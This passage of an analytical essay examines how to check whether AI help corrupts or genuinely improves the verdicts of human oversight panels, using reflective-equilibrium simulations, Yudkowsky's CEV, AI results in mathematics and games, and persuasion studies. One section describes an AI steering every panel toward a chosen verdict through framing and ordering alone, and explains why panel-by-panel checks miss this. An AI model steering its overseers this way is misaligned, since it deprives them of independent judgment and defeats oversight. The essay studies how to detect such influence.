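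*Account* is high when the commitments match what the theory implies. *Systematicity* is high when a few principles imply a lot. *Faithfulness* is high when the agent has kept its initial commitments, C₀. The overall score is a weighted average of the three. The agent picks the theory that scores best given its commitments, then the commitments that score best given that theory, and repeats these steps until neither changes. It breaks ties at random.

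The illustrative version has seven sentences and their negations. Sentence 1 implies sentences 3, 4 and 5 and rules out 6. Sentence 2 implies 5, 6 and 7 and rules out 4. The sentences have no content in the model, but they could be about housing. Sentence 1 might be the principle that people without homes come first, and sentence 2 the principle that existing residents come first. Sentence 4 might support taller blocks, and sentence 6 might give residents a veto.

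Beisbart and colleagues tried four starting points, with weights of 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.1 for faithfulness:

- An agent that accepts 3, 4 and 5 adopts sentence 1 as its only principle, because that one principle explains all three.
- An agent that also accepts 2 has contradicted itself, since 2 rules out 4. It drops 2 and ends in the same place.
- An agent that accepts 3, 4, 5 and 7 and rejects 6 drops 7, and also ends there.
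- An agent that accepts 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 could end with either principle. In housing terms, it likes both taller blocks and the residents' veto.

In the run they describe in detail, the fourth agent first adopts sentences 2 and 3 as its principles. It then gives up sentence 4, the one about taller blocks, to bring its commitments into line with them. Next it drops 3, first as a principle and then as a commitment, because a single principle is simpler. It ends with sentence 2 alone. At the first step, however, a theory of 1 and 7 would have scored just as well. Starting from that theory, the agent would have reached a different final position that is equally good by its own standards, so which of the two it reaches is a matter of chance.

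In 500 runs from random starting points, the method reached the highest score available from the starting point 95 per cent of the time. The agents may still have disagreed with one another, because each starting point can have its own best position, or several.

Later simulations with the same model measured agreement directly, using 13,000 randomly generated sets of arguments about seven sentences, with two random starting points for each set. The weights were 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.1 for faithfulness. The results below cover only runs that ended in a full equilibrium, where the score is the highest available and the commitments match the theory perfectly.

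| Question | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Does one starting point always lead to the same endpoint, however ties are broken? | 10,440 of 13,621 | 77% |
| If two starting points have one endpoint each, is it the same one? | 648 of 2,444 | 27% |
| Could someone hold both sets of commitments without contradiction before reflection? | 517 of 7,368 | 7% |
| Could someone hold both sets after reflection? | 2,260 of 7,368 | 31% |

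Reflection therefore brought agents' views closer together, but usually not into agreement. In another set of runs, agents started from each of the 2,186 non-contradictory combinations of views on the seven sentences. For a typical set of arguments, about 870 of these starting points led to a full equilibrium, with only about 22 different endpoints among them. Yet for all 30 sets of arguments in these runs, every sentence was true at one endpoint and false at another.

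These percentages are not estimates for human panels, because the sentences were meaningless, the starting views were random and the agents never spoke to each other. The amount of agreement also depends on the weights, and agents that give more weight to systematicity agree more often. The simulations do show that several endpoints can arise without ignorance, bias or bad logic.

Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, modelled people who consider cases one at a time, as philosophers do with thought experiments. When a case conflicts with a principle, a person in the model can ignore their intuition about the case, set the case aside, change the principle, or apply the principle less strictly. Two people who share a principle and every intuition might respond differently to the same conflicting case. Both would be using the method of reflective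 equilibrium correctly, but their responses could lead them towards different conclusions.

In the simulations, agents who reflected alone tended to diverge. Sharing intuitions, starting principles and ways of handling conflicts limited the divergence but did not always prevent it. Baumgaertner and Lassiter designed the model to make equilibrium easy to reach, so they expect people reflecting alone to converge no more than the agents did. They suspect that real communities reach agreement largely because their members talk. This should make a developer cautious about a unanimous reference group. Its members may agree because they spent two weeks together, and another group might agree just as firmly on something else.

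Reflection might also never settle. A contributor to *A couple of quick points about "reflective equilibrium"*, an online discussion, notes that a person's conclusions could keep changing as they go back over old arguments. If this happened to the members of a reference group, the group's verdict would depend on when the developer asked for it.

### Yudkowsky on extrapolations that scatter

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, faced the same problem on a much larger scale. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he proposed that a very powerful AI should begin by working out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, had grown up together for longer and were more like the people they wish to be. He named three ways this could fail to give a clear answer.

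*Spread* is unpredictability. A person might have a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on things nobody can predict today. *Muddle* is self-contradiction. For example, someone might refuse a banana if they got one but complain if they didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. At a short distance they would readily agree, at a medium distance they would need a long education first, and at a long distance they would not understand the wish.

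The housing groups that split 40, 40 and 20 show spread. A group is muddled if it would regret approving the draft and would also regret rejecting it. If a group approves the draft for reasons its members could have understood only after studying economics for a year, its verdict is at a medium distance.

Yudkowsky wanted the AI to avoid choosing among extrapolations when they diverge. Where humanity's course depends on decisions that people have not yet made, it should keep the options open and wait. If spread and muddle become too great, it should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down in a controlled way. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the proposal, keeps the condition that the AI acts only to the extent that most people, once extrapolated, would predictably want the same things.

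Yudkowsky also wanted less agreement for a warning than for a positive instruction. An 80 per cent chance that our very distant future selves will prize cheesecake, for reasons we cannot understand, is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes that exist. He came to doubt that such rules should be part of the AI's starting instructions, because compromises built in at the start may be hard to remove. By the end of the essay, he regarded the rules as something humanity might choose later.

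A developer could still use the idea. If reference groups disagree widely about the housing draft, the developer learns that the question is open, and could postpone approval or ask for a draft that more groups would accept. An objection that many groups share could block the draft even if they agree on little else.

Yudkowsky accepted that some path dependence would remain. Different starting definitions of what people want might settle into different final ones, each the best by its own standard. Even a bird singing outside the programmers' window might affect which one humanity ended up with. He found this acceptable as long as the result was a good place to live.

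### Comparing with a range of endpoints

Defenders of matched reflection can accept that unaided groups reach different verdicts. They can run many reference groups, record each group's verdict, and check whether the exposed panel's verdict falls within that range. In the housing example, approval, rejection and approval with amendments would all pass. If the exposed panel decided to abolish height limits across the city, and no reference group had come close to that, the developer would investigate.

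This reply answers the original objection, because an honest panel no longer fails just for reaching a different endpoint from one particular reference group. The simulations also give some reason to think the range would be informative, since hundreds of starting points led to only about 22 endpoints.

In the same simulations, every sentence was true at some endpoint and false at another, so an agent could accept or reject any single sentence and still be within the range. A yes or no to the housing draft may be just as uninformative. This suggests that the developer would learn more by comparing whole positions, including the principles a group relied on, the exceptions it made and the amendments it wanted. A panel that approved the draft because it thought existing tenants do not matter would stand out, even though 40 per cent of reference groups also approved the draft.

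All this requires many more people, a decision about how rare an endpoint can be before it counts as outside the range, and an estimate of how much real groups differ anyway.

### When the AI chooses the endpoint

A more serious weakness of a range is that every verdict can fall within it even when the AI is steering them all. Suppose the AI steers every panel that works with it to approval. Each panel's verdict passes, because 40 per cent of unaided groups also approve. But if ten panels work with the AI separately, all ten will approve, while the chance of ten unaided groups all approving is 0.4¹⁰, or about one in 9,500. A developer who checks panels one at a time will miss this evidence of steering, because it lies in how often the same verdict recurs.

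Because reflection is path-dependent, an AI may be able to influence a panel's verdict without saying anything false. It could open with rents rather than evictions, or describe crowded flats in vivid detail and give the evictions as a table. The more verdicts careful reflection can reach, the more influence an AI can have through such choices. Yet any one panel might have met the material in the same order by chance.

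Yudkowsky used the term *gerrymandering* for a human version of this, in which the programmers of his imagined AI would keep trying acceptable designs until they found one that suited them especially well. He thought they might be allowed about three attempts, which he counted as 1.6 bits of influence over the future, because choosing one option from three takes log₂ 3 bits of information. He thought they should be extremely reluctant to go through sixteen, which would be 4 bits.

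A similar measure works for panels. If pᵢ is the share of unaided groups that reach endpoint i, and qᵢ is the share of exposed panels that reach it, the shift in bits is

Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ / pᵢ), summed over all the endpoints that exposed panels reach.

The result is zero if the exposed panels split 40, 40 and 20, like the unaided groups. It is 1.3 bits if they all approve, and 2.3 bits if they all choose amendments, which only a fifth of unaided groups would do. The result measures how far the AI has moved the split, but not whether it did so with good reasons.

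An AI that selects among the verdicts unaided reflection could reach can do harm, because some of those verdicts are mistakes and not just reasonable differences. In the earlier example, half of all drafts were good, and unaided panels approved one bad draft in five. If an AI can secure approval whenever some unaided panels would have given it, every draft passes, and each approval of a bad draft is still within the range of unaided verdicts. An approved draft then has only a 50 per cent chance of being good, compared with 78 per cent when panels are unaided.

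An AI's selection of an endpoint matters even if every endpoint is equally sound. When evidence and argument leave several answers open, people settle the question by deciding what they care about most, and so partly decide what kind of people they will be. If an AI always settles it for them, they no longer make that choice. Many cities that use the same AI could also become more alike than they would otherwise have been. And the AI may favour an endpoint only because that endpoint is easy to satisfy, like the child in Armstrong and colleagues' example who asks whichever parent will name the more rewarding career.

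However, a concentrated pattern does not prove steering, because genuine learning should also produce one when the AI reveals a decisive fact. Suppose the AI points out a geological survey, buried in an annex, which shows that the ground near the stations cannot support tall buildings. Every panel exposed to the AI may then reject the draft, although only 40 per cent of unaided groups did.

The developer could try to separate these explanations by changing the AI's preference. Some panels would work with an AI that favours approval and others with one that favours rejection, and all panels would have the same documents. If each set of panels reaches the verdict its AI favours, the AI's preference explains much of the result. If both sets reject the draft after finding the survey, the survey is the better explanation.

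Even this would not settle every case. People become attached to the town they grow up in, and few would call that corruption, although a different childhood would have produced a different attachment. A misleading argument, meanwhile, may work for only one conclusion because it exploits a weakness that no argument for the opposite conclusion can exploit. Both sets of panels would then reach the same conclusion, just as they would if the argument were sound.

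## The view that AI can find sound reasons that unaided people would miss

If an AI gives the housing panel a sound argument that almost no reference group would think of, the comparison shows the same large difference as it would if the AI had brainwashed the panel.

Some critics of matched reflection expect AI to find such reasons more often as it improves. An AI that knows only a little more than its overseers can mostly teach them things that a reference group could also work out, but one that knows far more can teach them things the group would never reach. The difference between the two groups' verdicts therefore grows with how much the overseers learned, and a developer who treats every large difference as corruption will reject the most valuable help. This is the practical counterpart of the formal finding that an AI required to keep people on the course they would take without AI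 cannot help them improve on that course.

The argument assumes that people can recognize some good reasons that they could not have found themselves. If they couldn't tell good reasons from bad ones even after hearing them, an AI could change their minds but not teach them. The clearest evidence therefore comes from subjects where people can check an answer.

### A belief that experts would probably have kept

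A matrix is a grid of numbers, and computers multiply matrices constantly. The obvious method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes about n^2.81. The lowest power that any method can approach is called the *exponent* of matrix multiplication. It cannot be less than 2, because the answer has n² entries. Doubling n makes the work eight times as large if the exponent is 3, but only about four times as large if it is 2.

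Maier (2026) recounts in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that many researchers expected the exponent of matrix multiplication to be 2. They had little evidence for this. According to Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021), opinions came down to "a sense of how the world should be". The computer scientist Scott Aaronson often heard colleagues express extreme confidence in 2. He says in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that he was sceptical only because he saw no strong argument on either side.

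Between 1990 and 2024, researchers lowered the best known value of the matrix multiplication exponent from about 2.376 to about 2.371. In early October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that 9/4, or 2.25, is achievable. On 24 November it released another, which shows that nothing lower is achievable, so the exponent is exactly 9/4. OpenAI also wrote the proof of the exponent's value in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) describes how an outside project rebuilt the Lean proof and ran it through two separate checking programs.

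In a hypothetical case, a developer asks a panel of experts in September 2026 whether the exponent is 2, and 80 per cent say yes. Half of the panel then spend two weeks with an AI that has the November proof, while the other half, the reference group, spend two weeks with the published literature. Belief that the exponent is 2 falls to zero in the exposed half. It probably stays near 80 per cent in the reference group, since two more weeks would add little to 57 years of work. The difference of about 80 points is entirely due to genuine learning.

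Experts' comments from that autumn support this guess. After the October result, the computer scientist Bill Gasarch thought that either someone would get below 2.25, or nobody would for a while and he would begin to suspect that 2.25 was the true value. He admits in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) that it never occurred to him that anyone would prove that it was. Aaronson had not expected a proof of any value above 2 to be much easier than settling P versus NP, the field's most famous open problem.

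The October result could even have strengthened the wrong belief, because a drop in the record from 2.37 to 2.25 looks like progress towards 2. Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026) soon showed in *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* that the ingredients of the October proof cannot give anything better than 2.25, but this left open whether another method could.

The November proof reaches its result indirectly, through a problem about lists of words. It supposes that a faster algorithm exists and shows that using it repeatedly would allow more efficient versions of a certain kind of network, which tests whether all the words in a list are different. Companion papers prove that these networks cannot be that efficient, so the faster algorithm cannot exist. Experts who spent two weeks thinking about matrices would have had no particular reason to start with lists of words.

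People could follow the October method soon after they saw it, however. One of its main ingredients replaces three short polynomial multiplications with a single long one. Two of the short ones use the low and high ends of the long polynomial, and the third fits in between. In less than a month, Amanov and his co-authors had extended the result from the complex numbers to every field, meaning every number system with ordinary addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. By then, Shpilka's *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (2026) and Pass's *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) had also turned an abstract existence proof into explicit procedures.

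These papers show that the reasons are sound and that specialists can understand them, which makes this a case of learning. They are not evidence that people would have found the method without AI, because Pass starts from a lemma in OpenAI's paper and the others were written to explain OpenAI's proof.

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Nobody ran the matched comparison on matrix multiplication, so the 80-point difference is a guess. Chess provides some measurements. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, is stronger than any human player. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas that AlphaZero uses and people do not. They then tried to teach these ideas to four leading grandmasters, including former and current world champions.

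The researchers recorded the activity inside AlphaZero's neural network as it compared its chosen line of play with inferior ones. They searched for patterns that were consistently stronger along the chosen line, and treated each as a possible concept. They kept a pattern only if it contained information present in AlphaZero's games but missing from games between humans. They also required that another AI with no knowledge of the concept play positions involving it better after seeing examples. Finally, they collected positions in which the best plan depended on the concept to use as puzzles.

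In one position, White seems to have a strong attack on the black king, and most players would continue it by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves White's queen to start regrouping on the other side of the board. This relieves the pressure on the king and gives Black time to respond, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

The grandmasters first tried puzzles by themselves, then saw AlphaZero's moves, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), reports that each player worked through 36 to 48 puzzles and that their scores rose from 0 to 42 per cent, from 33 to 58, from 25 to 42 and from 38 to 44.

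Before teaching, four of the best players in the world found AlphaZero's move 24 per cent of the time on average, which gives a rough idea of the discovery rate. One of them never found it. After teaching, the average was about 46 per cent. Schut and colleagues use the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's term "zone of proximal development" for what a learner can do with guidance but not alone. A reference group would miss anything in that zone, while an exposed group could really learn it.

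The study is small, and a gain of six points amounts to very few puzzles. It had no group of grandmasters who practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. The scores also measure agreement with AlphaZero, which a player could achieve by imitation. The evidence that agreeing with AlphaZero means playing better comes from its results against other players.

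### Go players with and without AI

The board game Go comes closer to providing a reference group. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Its 37th move in their second game became famous because it broke with Go tradition. AlphaGo had estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play it, according to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*. The following year Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world, lost 3–0 to a later version. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* quotes his conclusion that "computers tell us that humans are completely wrong".

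Human play improved after a free program of the new kind appeared in early 2017. *Computers and chess masters* summarizes work by Choi and colleagues, who found that the quality of moves in human games had been fairly stable until then. It rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and levelled off about two points higher in less than two years. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

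Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) graded 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. After superhuman programs arrived, professionals made better decisions and tried new moves more often, and the new moves tended to be good. The players had evidently done more than memorize a few moves that AlphaGo often played.

In a separate study, Shin and colleagues found that players with access to AI improved significantly, while players serving in the South Korean army, who had no access, did not. A developer who used the army players as a reference group would have flagged the other players' new style as a departure from how players develop without AI, even though the new style was better. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of AI, because soldiers may also have had less time to practise.

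Programs graded the moves in this research, which would be circular without separate evidence from game results that the programs play well. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that no human has passed 3,900 on the Elo scale, while AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. The scale predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings, and a difference this large means the best human could expect to win about one game in 1,600.

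### How long people would take to find things themselves

A reference group that misses something in two weeks might have found it in two years. When researchers replayed human Go games from the last 300 years, the moves chosen by a program similar to AlphaGo Zero matched the players' moves more and more often as the games became more recent. Unaided players were slowly moving towards the style of play that the program reached by itself. After 2017, when such a program became publicly available, the match rate rose steeply. So people may have eventually found some of AlphaGo's ideas without AI, but much later.

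The history of science suggests that such waits vary widely. In the early 1960s the sociologist Robert Merton reported on 264 discoveries that he and Elinor Barber had studied, each made independently by two or more scientists. Of these, 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three, and the rest had between four and nine. Merton concluded that somebody else would eventually have made most discoveries if the original discoverer had not. But only about 20 per cent of the repeated discoveries came within a year of each other, and 34 per cent were ten years or more apart.

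These figures probably overstate a reference group's chances, because Merton counted only discoveries that people made more than once. But scientists usually stop looking for something once they hear that a colleague has found it, which prevents many second discoveries.

Later researchers, including Derek de Solla Price and Dean Simonton, tried to estimate what such lists leave out. They noticed that the numbers of discoveries with two, three or more finders roughly match the results of a random search in which each discovery has about one finder on average. Such a search leaves 37 per cent of the available discoveries with no finder, 37 per cent with one and 26 per cent with more than one. So only about 42 per cent of the discoveries that somebody makes get a second finder, and that is with a whole profession searching for years, whereas a housing panel has a few dozen people and two weeks.

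Finding a sound reason can take tools as well as time. In November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem that had been open since the 1970s. If one company's AI had taught this result to a panel, a reference group with the other company's AI could have reproduced it, but a group without AI almost certainly could not have. A low discovery rate among unaided people may therefore show only that they lacked the necessary tools.

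For hard questions, a reference group's failure to reach the new verdict in two weeks is weak evidence that the verdict is unsound. More time would help, but a developer cannot wait ten years to approve a housing policy.

### When no proof or game result is available

In mathematics, a false alarm from the comparison would do little harm. A developer who saw the 80-point difference among the experts could run the Lean proof through a checker and confirm that their verdict was correct. In chess and Go, the developer could test the exposed players by having them play some games. The comparison does harm when no such check is available, because the developer must then either reject a verdict that may be right or accept one that may be corrupt.

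Most moral questions have no rules or procedure that can settle the answer. In games the rules decide who won, and *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* describes games as a rare case of people adopting strategies that machines discovered. Mathematical proofs can be checked by a program if they are written out in a language such as Lean. In October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts in algebraic geometry, none of them written out in Lean, after a sign error came to light. A moral argument is more like those manuscripts than a Lean proof, since no program can check every step of it.

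Still, people may learn things about morality that others would miss. The journalist Christopher Hitchens doubted that waterboarding amounted to torture until he underwent it in 2008, and afterwards he wrote that it did. Similar journalists who had the same reports but not the experience might well have kept their doubts, yet few people would say that the experience had corrupted him. But if someone insisted that pain and fear had distorted his judgment, no experiment could settle whether they were right.

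Suppose an AI points out to the housing panel that nobody consulted the people who would live in the new blocks, because they have not moved to the city yet. It argues that their interests should count as much as those of existing tenants. Approval rises from 30 to 70 per cent among the exposed overseers, but only from 30 to 35 per cent in the reference groups, none of which thinks of the argument. There is no proof that future residents should count equally, so the developer needs some other sign that the overseers have learned something.

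A week later, the developer asks each overseer to write down why they changed their mind, without AI or notes, and to apply that reason to a new case, such as a plan to build flats on a playground. Overseers who were merely worn down may have little to write, and those who remember only a slogan may struggle to apply it to the new case.

Wu's experiment with swapped answers showed that people can give fluent reasons for choices they never made. Applying a reason to a new case is harder to fake, but someone can understand a bad argument and apply it consistently. The test can also fail people who are right. Aaronson now assumes that proofs released by OpenAI and Anthropic are correct unless he hears otherwise, although he thinks people may need years to understand them. Schut and colleagues found AlphaZero's concepts hard to put into words without oversimplifying them, even though grandmasters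 could learn to use them.

Exposed overseers could explain the reason for their verdict to members of the reference group, who had no contact with the AI. The AI's charm, patience and knowledge of each person's weak points cannot affect these listeners directly. If approval among them rises from 35 to 65 per cent, the argument evidently accounts for most of the difference between the groups. If approval stays at 35 per cent, the AI's manner may have mattered more than its reasons.

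But bad ideas also spread from person to person, as in the attack that Dai described to Christiano. Listeners may also agree because they like or respect the colleague. Written explanations from strangers would reduce that problem, but readers may then reject a sound reason because the overseer writes badly. Each listener has also been indirectly exposed to the AI's reasoning, so the developer cannot use them as an unexposed person on that question again.

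The developer could test the AI's argument by rewarding a critic for finding flaws in it in front of undecided people. A good critic might find that the AI had left out what happened to existing tenants in other cities, or had used "interests" in two different senses. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 that developers train AI systems through debates of this kind. They hoped that telling a convincing lie would be harder than refuting one.

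A critic may miss a flaw, especially if the argument is beyond human ability and the critic has to be another AI, since two systems that learned from similar data may have the same blind spots. A critic can also be too persuasive and talk the audience out of a sound view. Even a fair debate may not produce a clear result, because some objection to a moral position usually remains and, unlike a gap in a proof, it doesn't settle the question. If the critic replies that a city owes more to people who already live there, for example, the audience must still decide how much weight that deserves, which is close to the question the panel began with.

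The developer could also test whether the same AI makes overseers more accurate on questions with known answers, for example by asking them to predict what happened to rents after policies that other cities have already tried. Good results would be a reason to trust the AI's use of evidence. They would be a much weaker reason to trust its views on what a city owes to future residents, because an adviser who predicts rents well may still judge fairness poorly.

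An argument that passes all of these tests is more credible than one that passes only one. But every test except the questions with known answers depends on how people react to the argument. An argument that appeals to a weakness most people share could still be easy to restate, convince people who hear it second-hand and win the debate. So the tests are better at detecting influence from the AI's manner, or from its hold over particular people, than at detecting a mistake that nearly everyone would make.

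### Whether careful people would choose to have AI help

A further argument against matched reflection is that it excludes AI help. When people reflect seriously on a hard question, they read, consult experts, use instruments and sometimes seek out new experiences. They would probably want good AI help too, if it were available. If so, the overseers' verdict should match what people would conclude with the help they would choose, which makes aided reflection the better standard. Aaronson compares the recent wave of mathematical results to the first views through a microscope or a telescope. It would be odd to judge an astronomer's change of mind by asking colleagues who had no telescope, and the same applies to judging overseers' changes of verdict by unaided reflection.

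This argument also answers a common worry about idealized reflection, that people who think in calm and safety will miss what others learn from hard experience. If an experience would improve their judgment, they can choose to have it when they are ready. They could treat AI the same way, perhaps by thinking about the housing question on their own for a month before consulting an AI.

Defenders of the no-AI standard reply that someone has to decide which help is good. Early telescope users could point one at a distant building and then walk over to check the image. People have few such ways to check a moral adviser. If they pick an AI by unaided judgment, the result is only as reliable as that judgment, and if they ask an AI to pick, they need a reason to trust that AI as well.

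People are also not very reliable at judging AI help without aid, since most users of the biased autocomplete tool thought it was balanced. A group that chose its own AI might well choose one that flattered its members.

Mathematicians have a partial solution, which is to trust as little as possible. Someone who accepts the 9/4 result because of the Lean proof has to trust that the short statement at the top of the proof means what it seems to mean and that the checking program works, but they don't have to trust OpenAI's AI. People can examine both the statement and the program. The outside audit used two different checkers in case one had a fault, but nobody has a comparable checker for moral arguments.

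People could instead extend their trust in steps. They might start with help they can easily verify, such as finding a passage in an annex, and use it to evaluate an AI that summarizes evidence. They could then use both to evaluate an AI that offers arguments. But errors can build up. If each of ten steps has an independent 95 per cent chance of being sound, the chance that all ten are sound is only about 60 per cent. Another problem is that an AI that behaves well on tasks people can verify may behave differently on tasks they cannot.

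The reference group could therefore decide beforehand what sort of help the exposed panel should get, instead of predicting the right verdict on the housing draft. It might allow an AI to search documents and raise objections to every position, but forbid it to tailor arguments to individual overseers. The panel could then use a method that unaided people had approved to reach conclusions that no unaided group would have thought of. The approval would be worth more if the group could see how earlier panels had done under the same rules, though for moral questions somebody would still have to judge which panels had done well.

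## What the unexposed group must be given, and whether it can stay unexposed

A fair comparison gives the reference group the same evidence as the exposed overseers, but "the same evidence" can mean several things. The housing panel started with the draft and its annexes. Over the next two weeks, the AI added facts from outside the annexes, arguments about what those facts meant, and hours of conversation. The developer has to decide how much of this to pass on to the reference group.

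Someone who thinks a sound change of mind is one that would have happened without AI will want to give the unexposed group nothing from the AI, but anyone who expects AI to find good reasons that people would miss will want to pass on at least the facts, and probably the arguments.

### Four versions of the same evidence

Suppose the developer can afford four reference groups. Approval starts at 30 per cent in all of them, and two weeks with the AI have raised it to 70 per cent in the exposed panel. The results might look like this:

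| What the group receives | Approval after two weeks | Gap to the panel | What could explain the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original file only | 35% | 35 points | Anything the AI contributed |
| The file and the AI's facts, checked by a third party | 50% | 20 points | Arguments, false claims, conversation |
| The file and the AI's arguments as plain text, with no author named | 62% | 8 points | Conversation, or knowing that the source was an AI |
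| The file and the same arguments, delivered by a person | 67% | 3 points | Something peculiar to the AI, or chance |

Comparing the exposed group with the group given the original file shows the AI's whole effect, both good and bad. Only that second group is strictly unexposed, because the others receive material that the AI chose. Even so, the AI wrote the draft, and any explanatory notes in it are the AI's arguments, so the developer could remove them and leave only the policy.

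For the second group, someone with no stake in the verdict reads the panel's conversations, lists the facts the AI brought up and discards the false ones. Approval is 15 points higher than with the file alone, so facts that survive checking seem to explain part of the change. But true facts can be one-sided. If the AI described five cities where taller blocks lowered rents and left out five where they did not, all five facts would pass the check. The reference group would then make the same mistake as the panel, and the gap between them would shrink even though the AI had misled both. The checker could also look for omitted cases and add them to the file. If approval in the reference group then fell, the developer would have good evidence that the AI's selection had misled the panel.

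The plain-text group reads the AI's arguments without knowing where they came from. If approval in this group reaches 62 per cent, most of the change comes from the AI's arguments and little from talking with it. The other 8 points are not necessarily corruption, because conversation also lets people ask about a clause they misunderstood.

In the last version, a housing officer learns the AI's arguments, presents them and answers questions. Any remaining gap must come from something the officer lacks, such as the AI's speed or its ability to adapt to each overseer. The officer must not add new arguments, which is difficult when people ask questions. An unusually likeable officer might also push approval above 70 per cent, so the developer would need several officers.

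The steps between the groups do not exactly separate the effect of the facts from the effect of the arguments. A geological survey, for example, may mean nothing to people until someone explains what it implies for tall buildings. The fact and the argument then have an effect only together, but the table would attribute all of it to the argument.

### How much conversation adds

Experiments have compared some of these versions, but they measured the opinions of ordinary participants rather than the verdicts of overseers. The largest comparison of conversation with text is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). Across three experiments, 76,977 British adults rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100 before and after an AI tried to persuade them. Most talked with the AI for two to ten turns, while some instead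 read a 200-word persuasive message that an AI had written.

Conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinions 2.94 points, or 41 per cent, further than its written message. With the later GPT-4.5, the difference was 3.60 points, or 52 per cent. The written messages therefore had roughly two-thirds of the effect of a conversation.

This probably overstates what conversation itself adds. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, long enough to include many more facts than a 200-word message. In the same experiments, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. To isolate the effect of conversation, researchers would have to give the readers everything the AI said in someone else's conversation.

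Experiments on conspiracy theories come closer to separating facts from persuasive delivery. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) found that a dialogue with GPT-4 Turbo reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory they held by about 20 per cent, and that the effect lasted two months. *Science* later published an expression of concern about inconsistent screening of participants. The estimate was still about 20 per cent after a September 2026 correction to the data, which covered 2,094 screened participants.

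*Just the facts* tested which features of such dialogues matter by assigning 1,297 people to eight versions of a dialogue with GPT-4. The dialogue still worked when the AI offered factual information without otherwise trying to persuade, when it was concise, and when participants knew that it aimed to change their minds. It had no effect when the AI tried to persuade people without presenting counterevidence. This suggests that a group given the checked facts would make much of the same change. However, the AI chose facts that answered each person's reasons for believing the theory, whereas everyone in a housing group would receive the same list.

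A general list may have less effect. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* reports an experiment with 789 Americans in the days after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024. Some had a five-turn conversation with an AI about their conspiracy belief. Others read a fixed fact sheet about the attack or talked with an AI about something else. Belief was 0.38 standard deviations lower after the conversation about the conspiracy than in the comparison groups. An analysis of the wording suggested that the AI had rebutted claims and also encouraged critical thinking and caution. A third party who copied only the facts into the housing file would omit that encouragement, which might be the most useful thing the AI had done.

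Leaving out the author's name may matter less. In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, 955 people talked to an AI presented as either an AI tool or a human expert. Belief fell in both cases, with no significant difference between them. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 12 percentage points on average, according to PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*.

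An AI's tone is harder to remove from its arguments than its name. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 304 people saw AI answers that varied in detail and confidence. Detailed answers in a moderately confident tone changed beliefs most. Very confident answers also moved people towards the AI's position, but made fewer of them switch sides. An editor who turns the housing AI's arguments into plain text must therefore decide whether to keep each "probably" and "clearly", and either choice could affect the verdict.

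For arguments from a person, the best evidence is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuaders, including 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing, but the AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further. When the researchers limited an AI to messages of human length at human speed, it did no better than debaters who had since received coaching (a difference of 0.0 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6). The debaters used their own arguments rather than the AI's, so their task was not quite the same as the housing officer's, but the result suggests that an AI's advantage over a skilled person lies mostly in how much it says.

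People who change their minds because of content have not necessarily learned something. In the 2026 experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up. In the 2025 experiments, a version of GPT-4o told to argue with information was accurate in only 62 per cent of its claims, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. If the plain-text group matches the housing panel, the developer learns that the AI's words were enough to produce the change. To find out whether the words were true, the developer still needs the third party, who might have to discard more than a third of the AI's claims.

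### What counts as the same time

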